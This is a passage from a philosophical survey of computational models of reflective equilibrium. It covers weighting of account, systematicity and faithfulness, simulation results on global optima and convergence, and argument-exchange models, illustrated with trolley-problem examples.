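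She could have adopted r2 alone at step 1, but didn't because account squares the total mismatch, so each further mismatch lowers the score by more. Removing r3 from the theory always raises the score by 0.011 through systematicity. At step 1 the theory already contradicted r4 and implied two sentences on which she had no view, so one more mismatch would have lowered the score by 0.030 through account. At step 3 everything else fits, and the same mismatch lowers it by only 0.007. She can now drop r3 because the rest of her view fits together better, even though she has received no new argument against it.

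At step 4 she also gives up r3 as a commitment, since her theory no longer implies it. This raises the score by only 0.001. Under the formulas, she makes this revision only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness, and here the ratio is 3.5 to 1. An agent who gave slightly more weight to faithfulness would keep r3 as a commitment that no principle explains.

By the end, she has given up two of five mutually consistent judgments in exchange for a single principle. Beisbart and colleagues think this is what one should expect of reflective equilibrium. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much a unified view is worth, and in this case systematicity has more than half of the total weight. In their robustness analysis, the results were the same throughout a larger region of weights around the ones they chose, apart from the random choice in case C. Later simulations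 examined how often such ties lead people to different equilibria.

### How often the process finds the best state

To see whether the four cases were typical, Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations. The first set kept the weights and the seven-sentence structure but drew the initial commitments at random. In 95% of these runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibrium states, so about 71% of the runs ended in full equilibrium. The second set kept the structure and the initial commitments of cases A to D but drew the weights at random. In this set, 88% of the fixed points were global optima, and 65% of those were full equilibrium states, so about 57% of the runs ended in full equilibrium.

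Some optima are not full equilibria because account is only one of the three measures. If faithfulness has enough weight, the best state may include a judgment that the theory doesn't imply, such as r3 for the more conservative agent.

The process can also miss the global optimum, because the agent never revises her theory and her commitments at the same time. This happens in the trolley example when the pool includes s5, the principle against killing one person as a means of saving others, which implies s1 and s3 but not the negation of s2. With the same weights as before and the initial commitments s1, s2 and s3, the agent first chooses the theory consisting of s5 and s2. She then accepts everything it implies: s1, s2, s3, s5 and not-s4. The score is 0.986, and no single step can raise it.

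But two other states score 0.996. One is built on s4, as before. The other has s5 as its only principle and s1, s3 and s5 as its commitments, so the agent has no view about the switch. To reach it from her fixed point, she would have to drop s2 as a principle and as a commitment at the same time. If she dropped it only as a principle, her score would fall to 0.912. She therefore stays where she is, with two principles and all three of her original judgments.

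Many people would prefer her fixed point to either optimum. It is consistent, explains two of her judgments by a plausible principle, and keeps all of her judgments. It scores lower because adding a second principle lowers the score by 0.014, while losing a judgment lowers it by only 0.004. So when a fixed point is not a global optimum, the problem may be with the score rather than the process.

Beisbart and colleagues mostly judge the process by its results. On this view, other rules of revision would be better if they reached global optima more often. They call this position *consequentialism*, and they call the view that the process itself provides the justification *proceduralism*. A consequentialist who accepts the score must regard the agent with s2 and s5 as less than fully justified, while a proceduralist need not. The model can represent either view, since one could add conditions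 on the process to the definition of an equilibrium state.

The high success rates come from a single structure with seven sentences and two main principles. Beisbart and colleagues present them as part of a proof of concept, which shows that the method can be specified consistently and that the specified version often works on this topic. Readers can try other topics with *Rethon*, a Python package that implements the model.

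### Fixed backgrounds, equal judgments and exhaustive search

The model's only components are commitments and a theory, so it represents narrow equilibrium unless background theories are built into the arguments of the dialectical structure. Beisbart and colleagues also suggest adding a background theory explicitly and forbidding the agent to contradict its consequences. In both cases, the background theory restricts what the agent may believe but is never revised. The model also provides no way to check whether background theories have the independent support that Daniels required.

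The model also gives every commitment the same weight. A person may be certain that a judge must not frame an innocent person and only fairly confident about the switch, and Goodman thought that such differences should affect what she gives up. Beisbart and colleagues say that individual weights would be easy to add, but that they left them out to keep the number of parameters small.

In the trolley example, however, such weights would not by themselves protect the judgments. If losing s2 added 2.5 to the faithfulness distance instead of 1, with everything else as in the original pool of four sentences, the score of the state built on s4 would fall to 0.961. The best state would then be the one with s2 as its only principle, at 0.975, and the agent would keep s2 but give up s1 and s3. The state that keeps all three judgments would still score 0.913. A better measure of systematicity would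 probably protect her judgments more than weights on her commitments would.

Another objection is that account requires only that the theory imply the commitments. If accounting for a judgment is like explaining it, this may be too weak, because a sentence can imply a judgment without explaining why it is right. Beisbart and colleagues again leave it to the modeller to choose suitable sentences and arguments. They add that, on some views of explanation, explanatory hypotheses typically have more consequences than others, so explanatory power may show up in the inferential relations. This reply is reasonable when a broad principle implies many of the agent's commitments and so raises account. It is less convincing for systematicity, which does not distinguish a broad principle from a narrow one when each is the only principle in its theory.

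Finally, the agent searches far more thoroughly than any person could. Each time she revises her theory, she considers every consistent set of sentences and works out what each implies. Each time she revises her commitments, she considers every minimally consistent set, and with 20 sentences there are about 3.5 billion of these. The adjustments Goodman described are much more piecemeal.

Beisbart and colleagues point out that this objection affects only the process. The three measures and the definition of an equilibrium state would stay the same if the agent searched differently, for example by changing at most one commitment at each step. Later versions of the model limit the search in a similar way, and some also replace the squares with linear measures.

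## What the weights decide

With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent who starts with s1, s2 and s3 adopts the principle s4 and reverses her judgment about the switch. The idea of reflective equilibrium does not require these weights. As long as all three weights are positive, only three states can be global optima for the pool of four trolley sentences. The table shows how far each state falls short of a perfect score of 1. The last column uses linear measures, of the form 1 − x instead of 1 − x².

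| Outcome | Shortfall, squared measures | Shortfall, linear measures |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts s4 and reverses s2 | α_F / 16 | α_F / 4 |
| She accepts s4 and keeps s1, s2 and s3 | α_A / 16 | α_A / 4 |
| She keeps s1, s2 and s3 as separate principles | α_S / 4 | α_S / 2 |

The best state is the one with the smallest shortfall. If account has the least weight, she ends up accepting both s4 and s2, which contradict each other, although her initial judgments were consistent. She can keep her three judgments as separate principles only if systematicity has less than a ninth of the total weight with squared measures, or less than a fifth with linear ones. With weights of 0.50 for account, 0.15 for systematicity and 0.35 for faithfulness, she should reverse s2 under the squared measures but keep it under the linear ones.

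### Four variants of the model

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Andreas Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean varied the model in two ways. They replaced the squared measures with linear ones, because they found no argument for the squares in the original paper. They also replaced the exhaustive search with a *local* search, in which the agent may change her attitude to only one sentence at each step. Combining these options gives four variants, including the original model.

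Their chapter *Introduction* describes the simulations. For each pool size from six to nine sentences, not counting negations, they generated 50 random dialectical structures and 20 random sets of initial commitments. They ran every combination on each variant with 36 sets of weights, with each weight a multiple of 0.1 between 0.1 and 0.8, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. When several candidates tied, the program followed every branch instead of choosing one at random. It stopped before finishing 2,765 set-ups because they exceeded 400 branches or 100 steps.

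Freivogel and Cacean left out weights of zero because they break the model. If faithfulness has no weight, every theory with a single principle is part of a global optimum as long as the agent accepts exactly what the theory implies, whatever her initial commitments were.

The trolley example shows how much the remaining weights matter. Under the original measures, 15 of the 36 sets of weights make the agent reverse s2, another 15 leave her with the contradiction, and the other six produce ties.

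### The tipping line

The linear variants change their behaviour abruptly when account and faithfulness have equal weight. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to the same study, proves why. Hold the theory fixed, so that systematicity cannot change. With linear measures, the agent's score is then a constant minus

[α_A · d(C, T) + α_F · d₀(C₀, C)] / n.

Both distances are sums over sentences, so she can settle each sentence separately. Suppose she initially accepted a sentence that the theory contradicts or does not imply. Keeping it carries a penalty of α_A / n, and following the theory carries a penalty of α_F / n. She therefore keeps every such sentence if α_F is larger and follows the theory every time if α_A is larger. If she had no initial view on a sentence that the theory implies, accepting it removes a penalty of 0.3 · α_A / n and adds no faithfulness penalty.

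If account outweighs faithfulness, the commitments at a global optimum are exactly what the theory implies, and every global optimum is a full equilibrium state. If faithfulness outweighs account, the agent never gives up an initial commitment. In both cases, the weight of systematicity affects which theory the agent adopts.

The argument also applies to fixed points, since an agent who could gain by changing one sentence would not have stopped. It applies to local search too, because it never requires her to change more than one sentence at a time. But a fixed point with perfect account need not be a global optimum, because the agent may have settled on a poor theory.

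Squared measures allow compromise. Suppose the theory conflicts with *k* initial commitments and the agent settles *j* of these conflicts in the theory's favour. Her loss is proportional to

α_A · (k − j)² + α_F · j²,

which is smallest when *j* is close to k · α_A / (α_A + α_F). With four conflicts and equal weights, she gives up two commitments and keeps two. With linear measures and equal weights, all 16 ways of settling the four conflicts tie. When there is only one conflict, as in the trolley example, compromise is impossible and the squared measures also tip at equal weights.

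### Best states, full equilibria and consistency

The next table gives Freivogel and Cacean's results for each variant, averaged over all 36 sets of weights. Each fixed point counts once per set-up, however many branches lead to it.

| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that some branch reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibria | Fixed points with consistent commitments |
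|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, exhaustive (original) | 76% | 49% | 9% | 73% |
| Linear, exhaustive | 73% | 33% | 23% | 73% |
| Squared, local | 33% | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Linear, local | 45% | 14% | 20% | 82% |

In Beisbart and colleagues' simulations on one structure, 95% of the runs with random initial commitments ended at a global optimum. The original model is less reliable on random structures, and its success depends heavily on the weights. When systematicity has a weight of 0.7 and account 0.1, 98% of its fixed points are global optima, compared with 31% when account has 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each.

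Local search is more realistic than exhaustive search but much less successful. Its success rate falls as the pool of sentences grows, which is a serious problem because modellers need local search for large pools. Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's trolley article, for example, has 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion sets of commitments. An agent who changes one sentence at a time can also miss an improvement that requires two premises together. When systematicity outweighs account, however, the linear local variant finds global optima about as reliably as the exhaustive variants do.

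Full equilibria are rarer still. *Full RE States* reports that 11.5% of global optima are full equilibria with squared measures and 27.5% with linear ones. The linear figure is hard to interpret because every linear optimum is a full equilibrium whenever account outweighs faithfulness. The figure is also an average over optima, so set-ups with many tied optima count for more. Judging by the average number of optima for each set of weights, about half of all the linear optima come from three of the 36 sets, all of which give account and faithfulness equal weight. Freivogel and Cacean add that an inquirer may not need a full equilibrium if she only wants to make up her mind or thinks that justification comes in degrees.

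Consistency matters more, because most philosophers regard it as a minimum condition for coherence. About 55% of the random initial commitments were dialectically consistent. According to *Consistency*, the share among global optima was 74% with squared measures and 77% with linear ones. Beisbart and colleagues' definition of an equilibrium state also requires the theory to be consistent with the commitments, which lowers the shares to about 69% and 74%.

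When agents started with consistent commitments, the optimum introduced a contradiction in only 5% of cases with squared measures and 2% with linear ones. This happens to the trolley agent who gives account too little weight. When the initial commitments were inconsistent, only 50% of the optima removed the inconsistency with squared measures and 55% with linear ones. With linear measures, the optimum always removes the inconsistency if account outweighs faithfulness and never does if faithfulness outweighs account. The share of optima that remove it falls between 0% and 100% only when the two weights are equal.

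Freivogel and Cacean consider these rates satisfactory. That seems generous for a theory of justification, since a person who starts with contradictory beliefs has about an even chance of keeping a contradiction. The model favours consistent commitments only through account, which measures how well they match a theory that must itself be consistent. The results are therefore a reason to give account more weight than faithfulness.

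### One commitment and one principle

The original measure gives any theory with only one principle perfect systematicity, so an agent can score well by shrinking her view to one sentence that is both her only principle and her only commitment.

Such trivial outcomes made up about 1% of global optima with squared measures and 8% with linear ones. They were concentrated where faithfulness had little weight and systematicity had a lot. For some of these weights, nearly half of the linear variants' optima were trivial. In the linear local variant, trivial states made up only 6% of the distinct fixed points, but 32% of all branches ended in one. A single run is therefore much more likely to end in a trivial state than a list of possible endpoints suggests.

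Freivogel and Cacean propose several replacements for the measure. One of them, *effective content*, counts only what a theory implies beyond its own principles:

S_ec(T) = (|cl(T)| − |T|) / (n − 1).

A principle that implies nothing else now scores 0. But adding an ad hoc principle leaves the score unchanged, because it adds one sentence each to the theory and its closure. Another proposal, *relative effective content*, also divides by the square root of |T|, so an ad hoc principle lowers the score of any theory that implies something beyond its principles.

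The choice between effective content and relative effective content can reverse a moral verdict. Suppose the weights and the other two measures stay the same, and the five-sentence trolley pool includes s5, the principle against killing one person as a means of saving others. With effective content, the theory consisting of s5 and s2 preserves all three of the agent's judgments and is the global optimum, scoring 0.913 against 0.909 for the state built on s4. With relative effective content, the score for s5 and s2 drops to 0.836, so the state built on s4 becomes the optimum and the agent must give up her judgment about the switch.

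Freivogel and Cacean also want a measure to reward principles that work together. They tried a more elaborate measure that counts the complete positions a theory rules out, but it gave a lower score to a pair of principles that jointly imply four sentences (0.32) than to a pair that imply two sentences each (0.40). None of their proposals meets all six of their requirements. They have not run simulations with any of these measures and do not recommend replacing the original one yet. They also suggest splitting systematicity into separate measures, which would add more weights to choose.

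### Is the method too conservative?

Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium merely reshuffles a person's prejudices is right about the linear variants when faithfulness has more weight than account. The agent then keeps all her initial judgments, even contradictory ones. If faithfulness has no weight, her initial judgments have no influence. Whether the method is too conservative therefore depends partly on the weights.

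In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared the original model with two deliberately conservative procedures. *Streamlining* finds a minimal set of principles that implies the initial commitments, then adjusts the commitments to match the consequences of those principles exactly. *Simplistic adaptation* keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. Across 11,250 set-ups (225 dialectical structures × 25 sets of initial commitments × 2 sets of weights), he measured how far each procedure moved from the initial commitments, how often it preserved inconsistencies, and how simple the resulting principles were.

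With one set of weights, the model moved further from the initial commitments and found simpler principles than streamlining did, and it preserved fewer inconsistencies than simplistic adaptation. With the other, it was more conservative than streamlining, found principles about as simple, and was worse than simplistic adaptation at removing inconsistencies. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative if account and systematicity have enough weight.

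This answers critics who think that pursuing coherence never leads to substantial revision. It doesn't show that the revisions are improvements, because distance from the starting point measures only how much a person has changed her mind. A person who replaces decent but muddled judgments with a simple and cruel doctrine has also changed her mind a great deal.

A systematic prejudice is harder to correct. If an agent starts with only a single principle and everything it implies, her theory accounts for her commitments perfectly, it has one principle, and she is completely faithful to her starting point. Her score is therefore 1 whatever the weights, and she has no reason to revise anything. This is true of an agent who starts with s4 and its consequences, and of a consistent racist whose judgments all follow from one racist principle. Weights on account and systematicity help against scattered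 or conflicting prejudices, but they protect a systematic one. Only a new argument or an additional judgment that conflicts with the principle could lead such an agent to revise it, and the model provides neither.

### Who should set the weights

The method could use the same weights for everyone, but the simulations do not show which set is best. At most, they support requiring that account weigh more than faithfulness, which is true of 16 of the 36 sets. Even with that requirement, they cannot show how much weight to give a theory's simplicity.

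Freivogel argues in his dissertation that inquirers should choose and weigh theoretical virtues according to the aims of the inquiry. Freivogel and Cacean expect the context to narrow the range of weights and to indicate which variant to use. This is plausible when the aim is clear. A committee that drafts rules for many officials to apply has reason to prefer a small number of powerful principles, whereas someone trying to understand her own convictions has less reason to give them up for simplicity. But people who disagree about trolley cases often also disagree about what a moral theory is for, so the topic alone may not settle the weights.

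Letting the agent choose the weights is risky if she does so after seeing the results. In the trolley example, she could get whichever of the three outcomes she preferred and present it as the result of a calculation. She could instead treat her weights as provisional and revise them along with everything else, which would fit the spirit of Goodman's proposal. But the weights are not part of the epistemic state in the model, so she cannot use the achievement function to decide when to change them.

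A more modest rule is to choose a range of weights in advance and report the verdicts that hold for all of them. With the squared measures and the four trolley sentences, the agent should give up her judgment about the switch if faithfulness has less weight than account and less than four times the weight of systematicity. Someone who wants to keep the judgment must reject at least one of these conditions or question the list of principles, which contains only s4.

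## How many equilibria there are and whether people converge

Two people can agree on the weights, the principles and every argument and still end up with different views about the trolley example. Suppose one starts with s1, s2 and s3 and the other with s2 alone, so they don't yet disagree about anything. With the weights first used for the trolley example, the first person adopts s4 and reverses her judgment about the switch, as before. The second adopts s2 as her only principle and adds its one consequence, not-s4. Both are in full equilibrium states, but they contradict each other about the switch.

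### The no-convergence objection

Critics have argued since the 1970s that outcomes like this count against the method. Their argument has five steps:

1. People start with different commitments.
2. Reflective equilibrium preserves some of these differences, and it may create new ones when a person must choose between equally good revisions.
3. Several people can therefore follow the method without error and reach conflicting equilibria.
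4. A good method for investigating a subject leads people who follow it without error to agree in the end.
5. Reflective equilibrium is therefore not a good method for investigating subjects such as ethics.

Nobody disputes step 1. Singer and Brandt supported step 2 by arguing that the method is too conservative to remove the differences people start with. Daniel Bonevac also argued for step 2, but from the order in which people make revisions. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) quotes a 2010 passage in which Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe step 4 as something one might very well think. Michael Smith seems to hold that moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, is true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral outlook.

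Sem de Maagt developed the objection further. Reflective equilibrium gives no belief a special standing before the process starts, so he takes agreement between people to be its main sign that a belief is objective. If people's equilibria conflict, the method offers no ground for preferring one, and it is arbitrary which one a person accepts. A defender could restrict the starting points, as Rawls did by admitting only considered judgments. De Maagt replies that restrictions strong enough to secure agreement would provide most of the justification, and the method could not justify the restrictions. Kelly and McGrath accept this consequence and would admit only judgments that a person is already justified in holding.

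Simulations can test steps 2 and 3 for a particular version of the method, but not step 4, which is a claim about what justification requires. Researchers also need to distinguish three claims. *Intrapersonal convergence* means that one starting point leads to one outcome, and *interpersonal convergence* means that different people's starting points lead to the same outcome. *Anything goes* is the charge that the method can justify almost any view. A method could rule out most views without leading everyone to the same outcome.

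### Pairs of people with the same arguments

In a 2023 simulation study, Freivogel tested all three claims on Beisbart and colleagues' original model. He generated 13,000 random dialectical structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. For each structure he drew two sets of initial commitments with at least three sentences each, as if two people were thinking about the same topic, which gave 26,000 starting points. He used the weights from the trolley example because they had often led to full equilibrium states in a separate sample. The program again followed every branch when candidates tied.

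Freivogel counted only full equilibrium states as outcomes. He argued that anyone who stops in any other state can still improve, so a critic can't blame the method for where that person stopped.

| Question | Cases | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the starting point lead to a full equilibrium state? | 26,000 starting points | 13,621 (52%) |
| If so, does it lead to only one? | 13,621 starting points | 10,440 (77%) |
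| If both people have exactly one outcome, is it the same? | 2,444 pairs | 648 (27%) |

Intrapersonal convergence is common but not guaranteed. It fails when ties lead the same person to different outcomes, as in the seven-sentence example, where the person's initial commitments supported two rival principles equally. Interpersonal convergence is much rarer, even between two people who each have only one outcome. Freivogel considers 27% respectable for randomly generated topics and commitments, but he expects larger topics to produce more ties and larger groups to agree less often. He concludes that a single shared outcome is too much to ask.

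He therefore tested two weaker kinds of agreement. Two positions are *compatible* if someone could accept both at once without dialectical inconsistency. To measure their *similarity*, he adds 2 for each sentence on which they contradict each other and 1 for each sentence on which only one of them takes a side, divides the total by twice the number of sentences, and subtracts the result from 1. The two people in the trolley example start out compatible, with a similarity of 0.75, and end up incompatible, with a similarity of 0.25.

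Freivogel took the 3,940 pairs in which both people reached at least one full equilibrium state and compared every outcome of one person with every outcome of the other, which gave 7,368 combinations. The initial commitments were compatible in 7% of these combinations, and the outcomes were compatible in 31%. Compatible initial commitments led to compatible outcomes in 83% of cases, and incompatible ones did so in 27%. Similarity rose only slightly, and people who started far apart generally ended far apart.

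Part of the rise in compatibility, from 7% to 31% of pairs, comes from people removing contradictions from their own views rather than from people coming to agree. A person with inconsistent commitments is incompatible with everyone, while commitments in a full equilibrium state are always consistent. If random commitments were consistent as often as in Freivogel and Cacean's simulations (about 55%), both people would have consistent views in only about 30% of pairs, and the 7% of pairs that started out compatible would be nearly a quarter of these. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that removing contradictions accounts for most of the rise.

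People can also be compatible because they accept few sentences. Someone who accepts only s1 is compatible with someone who accepts only s2 and not-s4, although they have no accepted sentence in common.

Freivogel attributes most of the increase in agreement to systematicity, because it limits the theories a person can reasonably choose. The share of compatible outcomes rose when he gave systematicity more weight and fell when he gave it less. But systematicity also explains why some compatible starting points lead to conflict. The two people in the trolley example could both have kept s1, s2 and s3, but only with a theory of three separate principles. Each preferred a simpler theory, and those two theories contradict each other.

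### Does anything go?

The objection that "anything goes" can concern whole sets of commitments or single sentences. De Maagt worried that there might be as many justified sets as there are people using the method. To test this, Freivogel took 30 structures and started the process from every possible non-empty set of initial commitments, 2,186 for each structure. In the median structure, 870 starting points led to full equilibrium states, which contained only 22 different sets of commitments.

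This answers de Maagt's worry about the number of outcomes, but the reduction is less impressive than it looks, because in a full equilibrium state the commitments must be exactly what some theory implies. In the trolley pool of four sentences there are 80 non-empty sets of initial commitments, but only 35 non-empty sets meet this condition. The achievement function, with the usual weights, then reduces the 35 to eight. Each of the eight consists of a single principle, which is one of the four sentences or its negation, and whatever that principle implies.

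For single sentences, the objection is that whenever the method can justify a claim for one person, it can justify its negation for another. Freivogel found this in all 30 structures, where every sentence appeared in some outcome and so did its negation.

The model's measure of systematicity guarantees this result whenever each sentence and its negation can be accepted without inconsistency. Like the consistent racist, a person who starts with one principle and exactly what it implies never has a reason to revise, and any sentence she can consistently accept may serve as the principle. Seven sentences and their negations give 14 such starting points, which lead to 14 different outcomes unless some of the sentences imply each other. So in a typical structure, a person can reach well over half of the 22 outcomes by starting with them. More simulations with the same measure wouldn't change this.

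The possible outcomes from a single starting point included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs. The model therefore limits what a person can justify from her initial commitments, but no particular moral judgment is ruled out for everyone.

### One case at a time

Freivogel's agents know all the arguments from the beginning. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulate people who discover cases as they go, much as philosophers do when someone invents a new thought experiment. A case is a string of yes-or-no answers to questions about its features. A principle consists of a central case and a *tolerance*, the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle.

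Each agent starts with a principle and sorts cases one by one into those she accepts and those she rejects. Some cases come with an intuition that she should accept or reject them, and the rest come with none. If she has no intuition, or if her intuition agrees with the principle, she follows the principle. If they conflict, she has four options:

- ignore the intuition and follow the principle
- postpone the case
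- change the central case of the principle
- change the tolerance

In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, a reasoner may not revise her principle in a way that would reverse a case she has already decided. If she can't accommodate an intuition under this restriction, she postpones the case. When the case returns, she no longer has an intuition about it, so she meets each case at most twice and always reaches equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter call this intrapersonal convergence, but the same starting point may lead her to different equilibria.

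Even people who start with the same principle and the same intuitions can diverge, because a conflict between the two can have several good solutions. Suppose two people are deciding when it is permissible to kill one person to save five. They describe each case by whether the agent redirects an existing threat, whether she saves all five, whether the death is a side effect, and whether she is a private person rather than an official. Their principle permits killing in the central case YYYN, where an official diverts a trolley away from five people, and in any case that differs from it in at most one feature. Both also find killing intuitively permissible in NYYY, where a private person saves the five by creating a new threat, but the principle excludes this case because it differs from YYYN in two features.

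Changing the central case to either YYYY or NYYN would bring the new case within tolerance, since both differ from it in one feature. Suppose one person chooses YYYY and another chooses NYYN. The next case is YYNY, in which a bystander diverts a trolley onto a looping track where one man's body stops it. Neither person has an intuition about this case, so each follows her principle. The first accepts it because it differs from YYYY in one feature, and the second rejects it because it differs from NYYN in three. All their later revisions must preserve these decisions.

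Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents who did not communicate. Cases had five features, which gives 32 cases and 128 non-trivial principles an agent could end with. If all 128 were equally likely, two agents would share one by chance less than 1% of the time. Some agents changed their central case in 90% to 100% of conflicts, some changed their tolerance that often, and others chose among the four options at random. The simulations also varied the starting tolerance and the share of cases with intuitions, from 2% to 100%, as well as whether agents shared a starting principle, met cases in the same order, and agreed on which features to change first.

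Ten agents who shared little of this ended up with close to ten different equilibria on average. A shared starting principle made the largest difference. Averaged over the other settings, even the best result for communities with different starting principles was worse than the worst result for communities with a shared one. The agents who changed their tolerance agreed most often, since they usually kept the same central case and there are only four non-trivial tolerances. But they sometimes lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases.

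Intuitions made agreement harder, because each additional one may conflict with the principle, and two people may resolve that conflict differently. Agents reached few equilibria, and sometimes only one, when they shared a starting principle, a strategy, a ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would share all of this. When the agents' final principles differed, more often than not they also failed a looser test of overlap, which required the same tolerance and central cases that differed in at most two of the five features.

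The researchers also tested whether agents would converge more often if their intuitions followed a pattern. In some runs, agents had intuitions to accept only cases with a certain key feature and to reject only cases without it. This increased convergence when at most about 10% of cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference above that. The pattern was weak because intuitions could vary freely on the other four features, though adding another key feature did not change the result. Real intuitions about killing may be more orderly, and people whose intuitions all fit one principle might converge more often.

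### Agreement on justice alone

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that free societies will always contain several reasonable *comprehensive doctrines*, meaning religious, philosophical or moral outlooks on life as a whole. He hoped that citizens could still share a *political conception of justice*, each justifying it from within their own doctrine, and he called this an *overlapping consensus*. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used the optimization model to study when such a consensus is likely to form.

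In Lohse's simulations, a topic has 17 sentences: four comprehensive doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception. He set at random whether each doctrine implies, contradicts or is silent about each judgment. He then linked the doctrines to the political conception in 70 different ways. For each way he generated 100 structures, with ten sets of initial commitments per structure, which gave 70,000 runs. He used local search because he wanted conditions that might hold for real citizens and not only for ideal reasoners.

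The political conception ended up among the agent's commitments in about 35% of runs. The table shows how this share changed with the number of doctrines that had a given relation to the conception.

| Relation to the political conception | Share if no doctrine has it | Share if all four have it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctrine implies it | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| The doctrine contradicts it | about 40% | 0% |
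| The doctrine is silent about it | 39.4% | 0% |

Rawls assumed that doctrines must support the political conception, not merely be compatible with it. The results fit this assumption, but the set-up nearly guarantees that they do. Agents start with commitments about everyday judgments only, and the conception is connected only to the doctrines. If all the doctrines are silent about it, nothing can lead anyone to accept it. The 33.5% in the first row depends on links in which rejecting a doctrine implies the conception, and Lohse could not think of a real doctrine and conception related in this way. He proposes adding judgments about political cases, so that a citizen could accept the conception because it accounts for those judgments, even if her doctrine is silent. That would test Rawls's assumption much better.

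The 74.5% figure is also less encouraging than it seems, because it is one person's chance of accepting the conception. If ten citizens each had this chance independently, most would usually accept it, but all ten would do so only about 5% of the time. Lohse adds that a structure could promote consensus by leading everyone to the same doctrine, which would remove the pluralism that Rawls wanted to accommodate.

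### Why the studies sound so different

Freivogel reports that reflective equilibrium "promotes agreement to some extent", while Baumgaertner and Lassiter find convergence surprisingly difficult. Both can be right, partly because their agents start from different places. Freivogel's pairs were almost always incompatible at the beginning, so their agreement had plenty of room to increase. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's main results concern agents who start with the same principle, so reflection can only preserve their agreement or break it. The studies also use different standards. Freivogel compares agreement before and after reflection, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many different principles a group of ten ends up with. Freivogel's agents also usually fail to reach a single shared outcome, which is a stricter standard than increased agreement.

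Chance also plays a larger role in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model than in the optimization model, where it settles only exact ties and the score favours theories with few principles. Their agents have no overall score, so nothing later corrects an early choice that happens to lead to an awkward principle. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against judging one model by the other, because the models describe different kinds of reflection.

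Baumgaertner and Lassiter think their results apply to real people. They made the process as easy as they could, and they argue that if idealized agents can't reach a shared equilibrium, real agents won't do better. This argument is convincing about whether a person reaches an equilibrium at all, since every simplification makes that easier, but it is less convincing about whether different people agree. The rule against reversing earlier decisions guarantees that each agent finishes, but it also preserves the effects of every early choice. People who could reconsider might recover from some of these choices. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that guaranteeing that each person reaches equilibrium makes it harder for different people to reach the same one.

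Freivogel's more optimistic results have a similar weakness. Nearly half of his starting points never reached a full equilibrium state, and he left them out. To know what the method does for people who use it, we need to know how much the agents who started from them agreed. His topics also had only seven sentences, while Rechnitzer's application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle involves more than a hundred elements.

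### The pluralist reply

Neither model supports defending reflective equilibrium by claiming that everyone will reach the same outcome. Freivogel rejects step 4 of the objection, as Elgin and Rechnitzer do. On this *pluralist* view, two people can both be justified even if their equilibria conflict, because justification is relative to a person's *epistemic situation*. That situation consists of her initial commitments, the arguments available to her and the weights she gives to the three measures. Pluralists add that this does not make every position justified, because each situation permits only a few outcomes.

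The simulations support the last claim. With the usual weights, someone who starts with s1, s2 and s3 can't justify whatever view of the switch she likes. Pluralism is also plausible where people reasonably want different things from a theory, or where the question is what a particular person should think given everything she already believes.

But the reply does not help two people who want to know which of them is right. In the trolley example, one person is justified in thinking that the bystander may divert the trolley and the other in thinking that he may not. All they can learn from the method is that they started from different places. This is de Maagt's complaint, and counting outcomes can't answer it, because even two outcomes are too many if they give opposite answers to the question at hand. A moral realist could accept that both people are justified and add that one of them is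 mistaken, since justified beliefs can be false. She would then need some other reason to think that equilibrium leads towards the truth.

Freivogel also answers, following Scanlon and the philosopher Folke Tersman, that people who discover that others have reached very different equilibria should take this into account, which may lead them to revise their views. This answer is in tension with pluralism. If another person's equilibrium is as well justified as mine and simply reflects a different starting point, her disagreement gives me little reason to change my mind unless it suggests that one of us has overlooked something. A pluralist who relies on this answer therefore has to distinguish disagreements that reveal a mistake from those that merely reflect different starting points, and the model provides no way to do so.

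Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that real communities agree because their members influence one another. Judges follow precedent, so each decision limits the next, and teachers often tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept. Such influence could well produce the convergence that Baumgaertner and Lassiter's isolated agents lacked. But it might not satisfy the critics, who wanted agreement as evidence that people had found the right answer. Students who agree because a teacher told them the standard verdict provide no such evidence. Agreement would count for more if people reached it by giving each other arguments, which the agents in all three studies never do.

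## What exchanging arguments does to agreement

Betz's *Debate Dynamics* (2013) simulates agents who argue with one another, unlike Freivogel's agents, who know every argument from the start, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, who never speak to each other. Betz asked whether argument is an effective way to overcome disagreement and whether it brings opponents closer to the truth.

### One argument at a time

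At the start of a simulated debate, each agent holds a complete position on the same sentence pool. The agents then build up a dialectical structure by repeating two steps:

1. An agent adds an argument, taking its premises and conclusion from the pool.
2. Each agent whose position has become dialectically inconsistent moves to the nearest consistent position, which is the one that requires changing sides on the fewest sentences. If several are equally near, the agent picks one at random.

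The debate stops when the inferential density reaches a fixed threshold. In the simplest debates, Betz constructs the arguments at random. In others, the agent who speaks (the *source*) follows one of four strategies that take account of what a listener (the *target*) believes. Kopecky uses the same four strategies.

| Strategy | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | the source accepts them | the source accepts it |
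| Attack | the source accepts them | the source accepts it and the target rejects it |
| Convert | the target accepts them | the source accepts it |
| Undercut | the target accepts them | the source accepts it and the target rejects it |

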